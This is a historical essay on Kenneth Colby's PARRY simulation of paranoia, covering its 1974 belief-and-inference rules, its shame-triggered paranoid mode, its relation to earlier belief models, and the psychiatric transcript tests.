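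Mistrust was the 1971 program's closest equivalent to the credibility that ABS1 gave its informants, but it affected how the program interpreted remarks, not how far the program believed them. When mistrust passed a certain level, the program took ambiguous words as references to the Mafia, and compliments made it angry instead of calming it down. Mistrust also responded to threats and insults rather than to errors, so an interviewer who lied politely could keep the simulated patient's trust more easily than a doctor who told him he was ill.

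In December 1972, Colby and Hilf's *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* listed what PARRY still lacked, including "a rich conceptual memory of beliefs useful in making inferences". The earlier work had been about this kind of memory, but the group's best-known model still didn't have it five years after Colby's first paper on belief change.

### Fifty beliefs about an interview

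*The Interaction of Inferences, Affects, and Intentions, in a Model of Paranoia* (Faught, Colby and Parkison, 1974) describes the next version of PARRY, which had about 50 beliefs and about 150 rules of inference. The beliefs covered only matters on which the evidence could change during one interview, such as whether the doctor wanted to help. The program stored the patient's age, job and history separately as fixed facts.

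Each belief had a truth value from 0 to 10. Zero meant no information, and at 10 the program concluded that the belief was true. Most beliefs about the doctor started at 2. A belief and its negation had separate values, so evidence that the doctor wanted to help did not lower the value of the belief that he didn't.

A rule had one or more conditions and a consequence. A condition could be a typed remark, a belief that had reached 10, a belief that had not yet reached 10, or a measurement such as the level of fear. If all the conditions held, the program either set the consequence to 10 or added a few points to it.

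After each remark, the program made a list of candidate rules, usually 10 to 20, in which some condition had just become true. It tried them in turn, skipping any whose consequence was already true. Whenever a belief reached 10, the program added to the list every rule that had this belief as a condition, and it continued until the list was empty. Suppose the interviewer types "you are crazy". Four rules from the memo's appendix then apply:

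| Rule | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| IF074 | The remark "you are crazy" | "The doctor believes Parry is crazy" goes from 2 to 10 |
| IF122 | The same remark | "The doctor is hostile" goes from 2 to 10 |
| IF095 | The doctor is hostile | "The doctor does not want to help" gains 7 points and goes from 2 to 9 |
| IF096 | The doctor believes Parry is crazy | "The doctor does not want to help" gains 5 points and reaches the maximum of 10 |

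Neither of the last two rules would be enough alone, since they would bring the belief only to 9 or 7. Together they are enough, and the new conclusion can make further rules candidates. The rule for "the interview has been very bad" also becomes a candidate, because one of its conditions is that the doctor thinks Parry is crazy, but it fails unless the program has also concluded that the doctor is playing games.

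Each belief in PARRY had a list of the rules that used it as a condition, so the program could go straight from a belief to its possible consequences, much like following the links of a belief graph forwards. Faught and colleagues described no similar list for going backwards from a belief to the reasons for it. PARRY's rules were also narrower than ABS1's. ABS1's rule "x is a banker implies x is rich" applies to anyone, while PARRY's rules about the doctor applied only to the person at the keyboard.

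Unlike ABS1, which had to choose one answer to a question, PARRY could leave the question open by keeping the values of a belief and its opposite below 10. It could also conclude both that the doctor wanted to help and that he didn't. The program noted such contradictions but did nothing about them. Ordinary rules also couldn't take back a conclusion. Two rules subtracted points from "the doctor is being helpful", but the program skipped them once that belief had reached 10. The patient in his normal state could therefore add beliefs but not give them up, like Abelson and Carroll's right-winger.

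PARRY's judgement of the doctor's honesty looks more like ABS1. "I agree" and "I understand" each added 4 points to "the doctor has similar views", which started at 2, and the two remarks together were enough to establish it. If the doctor also wanted to interact, PARRY concluded that he was honest. This standard was cruder than the one Colby and Smith gave ABS1, because PARRY counted expressions of agreement without checking what the doctor was agreeing with. It could also conclude that a doctor was dishonest because he was hostile and wanted to know more about the patient, even if everything he had typed was true.

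PARRY also differed from the belief models in using these judgements mostly to decide what to do rather than what to believe. When PARRY concluded that the doctor was helpful, it added 7 points to the intention of getting help, which started at 2 and became active above 5. In the memo's sample interview, this happened after a few questions about the patient's name, age and work, and the patient brought up bookies at the next lull.

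One rule let trust in the doctor affect the delusions. If the interview had been helpful, and the doctor was a real doctor who wanted to help, had views similar to the patient's and wasn't abnormal, the program concluded "maybe the delusions aren't really true". This was the kind of change Colby had set out to study in 1967, but none of the other rules in the appendix used the conclusion.

### How shame overruled the evidence

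The 1974 version kept fear and anger but replaced mistrust with shame. Beliefs about the doctor's honesty and intentions took over much of the function of the single mistrust number. Shame had a special role because Colby's theory explained paranoia as a way of avoiding humiliation. In the theory, a person who is about to accept that he is inadequate anticipates the humiliation and blames someone else.

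Four beliefs could humiliate PARRY: that he was crazy, stupid, dishonest or worthless. Each had several near-equivalents, such as "Parry needs special treatment" for "Parry is crazy". Evidence for any of them raised shame, and if shame crossed a threshold, the program entered what Faught and colleagues called the paranoid mode:

1. It reset the humiliating belief to its previous truth value.
2. It inferred another belief that would explain the doctor's opinion, usually that something was wrong with the doctor. The memo's example is "The interviewer must be incompetent if he thinks I'm crazy".
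3. It lowered shame, though not to its earlier level.
4. It gave priority to an intention that made the patient attack, insult, lie or withdraw.

In PARRY, a question about medication adds 2 points to the belief "Parry needs special treatment", which starts at 0. If shame is already high, this small amount of evidence can trigger the paranoid mode, and the belief goes back to 0 however good the evidence was. Little else needs correcting after the reset, because no rule in the appendix uses "Parry is crazy" as a premise.

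In the sample interview, the doctor told the patient that he appeared to be very sick. The program concluded that the doctor thought the patient was crazy, and all three emotions rose sharply, but shame stayed below the threshold. Three turns later, the doctor asked whether the patient needed psychiatric treatment. This time the paranoid mode took over, and the patient refused to talk about it. At the next question, the program concluded that the doctor was abnormal and that doctors in general were bad.

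Faught and colleagues wrote that the doctor's opinion added evidence to the belief "self is crazy", but the appendix contains no rule that does this. Instead, its rules make the doctor's opinion raise shame directly. The difference matters for the theory, because in their description the patient comes close to accepting that he is crazy, while in the appendix he is hurt simply by knowing that the doctor thinks so.

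Each paranoid episode made the next one easier to trigger. Shame could no longer fall below half of the highest level it had reached, so a peak of 16 left it at 8 or more for the rest of the interview. The minimum levels of fear and anger also rose. An apology could end the paranoid mode, but a later insult would raise shame from a higher starting level.

Emotion could also lower the standard of proof. Normally "the doctor believes Parry is crazy" added only 5 points to "the doctor does not want to help", but when anger was high enough, another rule made PARRY conclude the second from the first immediately. In ABS1 it made no difference whether a conclusion was painful. Unlike a weighted average of evidence, PARRY could therefore represent a motive for refusing to believe something.

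### How direct was the descent?

Some of the links between the belief models and PARRY are well documented. Colby worked on all of these programs. Sylvia Weber, the second author of the 1971 paper, had also worked on the parser Spinoza II. The paper cites Spinoza II for the idea that a sentence expresses a conceptualization. Colby's group wrote the first PARRY in MLISP, which it had also used to write the data for the 1969 search experiments. Robert Abelson helped Colby design a test of PARRY.

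These facts show that the same circle of people kept working with some of the same tools and terms, but not that any part of ABS1 or the search program went into PARRY. A shared programming language is especially weak evidence, since programmers can use the same language to implement quite different theories.

None of the four references in the 1974 memo is to the belief papers from 1967 to 1969. In the introduction, Faught and colleagues contrasted PARRY with earlier belief programs, which they described as concerned with credibility judgements, belief structures and answering questions. They named no program, but the description fits ABS1. They objected that earlier simulations had usually dealt with inference, emotion or intention separately, while paranoia affected all three. The short reference list doesn't rule out influence, because one of the four works is the 1971 paper, which cites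 the search experiments.

Faught's *Motivation and Intensionality in a Computer Simulation Model* (1977), a doctoral dissertation that Colby supervised, traces PARRY's descent differently. It credits Abelson's 1965 model and Colby's 1964 neurosis model with the principles of attaching emotions to beliefs and having a program respond to the distress its own beliefs cause, then moves directly to PARRY. PARRY's resemblance to the neurosis program supports this account. Its paranoid mode changed a painful belief into an accusation, as projection did in the neurosis program, which ABS1 did not need to do.

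Colby's remarks suggest some continuity between the belief models and PARRY. In *Computer Simulation of Paranoia* (1974), a proposal for the book he published in 1975 as *Artificial Paranoia*, he noted that his 1973 chapter on belief systems briefly described the paranoid model, so he was evidently willing to count PARRY as a simulation of a belief system. But in the proposal he calls the theory "cognitive-affective" and puts the avoidance of humiliation at its centre. His draft chapter *A Symbol-Processing Theory of the Paranoid Mode* (1973) starts from an agent who wants a certain situation and believes that he must do something to bring it about. Colby was now using belief to help explain action, and was less concerned with what makes a statement credible.

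The most specific lesson Colby drew from the earlier work was that adding facts without improving the algorithm could make a program perform worse. He argued this in *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* (1975), replying to critics who complained that PARRY knew too little about the world, and added that "experience with belief-system simulations and theorem-proving programs has shown" it. He didn't name the simulations, but his group had built several. The lesson may explain why the 1974 PARRY had only about 50 beliefs, all of them about the interview. Another possible reason is that somebody had to write every belief and rule by hand.

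There is little evidence that PARRY's 1974 inference process took its methods directly from the belief models. Rules that lead from conditions to conclusions were common in artificial intelligence by then, so PARRY's designers didn't need ABS1 to think of them. The inference process is therefore best seen as a return to the general problem of the belief models, probably informed by what had gone wrong with them.

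### What the psychiatrists could judge

Twenty-five psychiatrists had interviewed the first PARRY by early 1971, and 23 of them called it paranoid. The other two took the patient's trouble with language as a sign of brain damage. Colby and colleagues considered this test too informal. It did not establish whether the judges could tell paranoid patients from other patients by teletype, or why they had called this one paranoid.

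In Colby and Hilf's stricter 1972 study, eight psychiatrists each interviewed a paranoid patient and PARRY by teletype, without knowing that one of the two was a program. The researchers then sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one patient was a computer model, and asked which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right and 20 were wrong. They sent the same pairs to 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right and 35 were wrong.

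Both groups did about as well as chance. But with only 41 replies, the result is compatible with a true success rate among psychiatrists of about 36% to 66%. The judges also couldn't ask their own questions. Colby and Hilf conceded that the program would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing conducted the interviews themselves.

Even a perfect score would be weak evidence about PARRY's beliefs. The version in this study had no rules for drawing conclusions about the interviewer. According to Faught, the 1974 version did have such rules, and it passed a harder test in which the interviewers themselves tried to tell the program from a human. Two programs that worked very differently could both pass for a patient, so passing can't be evidence for the belief structure that only one of them had.

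Colby had evidence that stored paranoid sentences alone weren't enough. When a program picked its replies from the list at random, psychiatrists rated its thought disorder at an average of 5.94 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 3.78 for PARRY and 2.99 for real patients. The rules for choosing a reply clearly mattered, but random choice is a weak baseline. A better test would have compared the 1974 program with and without its inference process. If judges couldn't tell the two versions apart, the 150 rules would have added nothing that an interview can detect.

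Colby called the objection that similar behaviour doesn't prove similar mechanisms "so true as to be an A-I truism". But he argued that nobody can observe the mechanisms of a mind directly, so a modeller has to propose analogies and judge them by their predictions and usefulness. He predicted, for example, that a person who became less sensitive to humiliation would be less inclined to think in the paranoid way. A therapist could test that with patients, and a positive result would support the part of the theory that concerns shame. It would not help decide whether people weigh evidence as PARRY did, because a much simpler program could make the same prediction.
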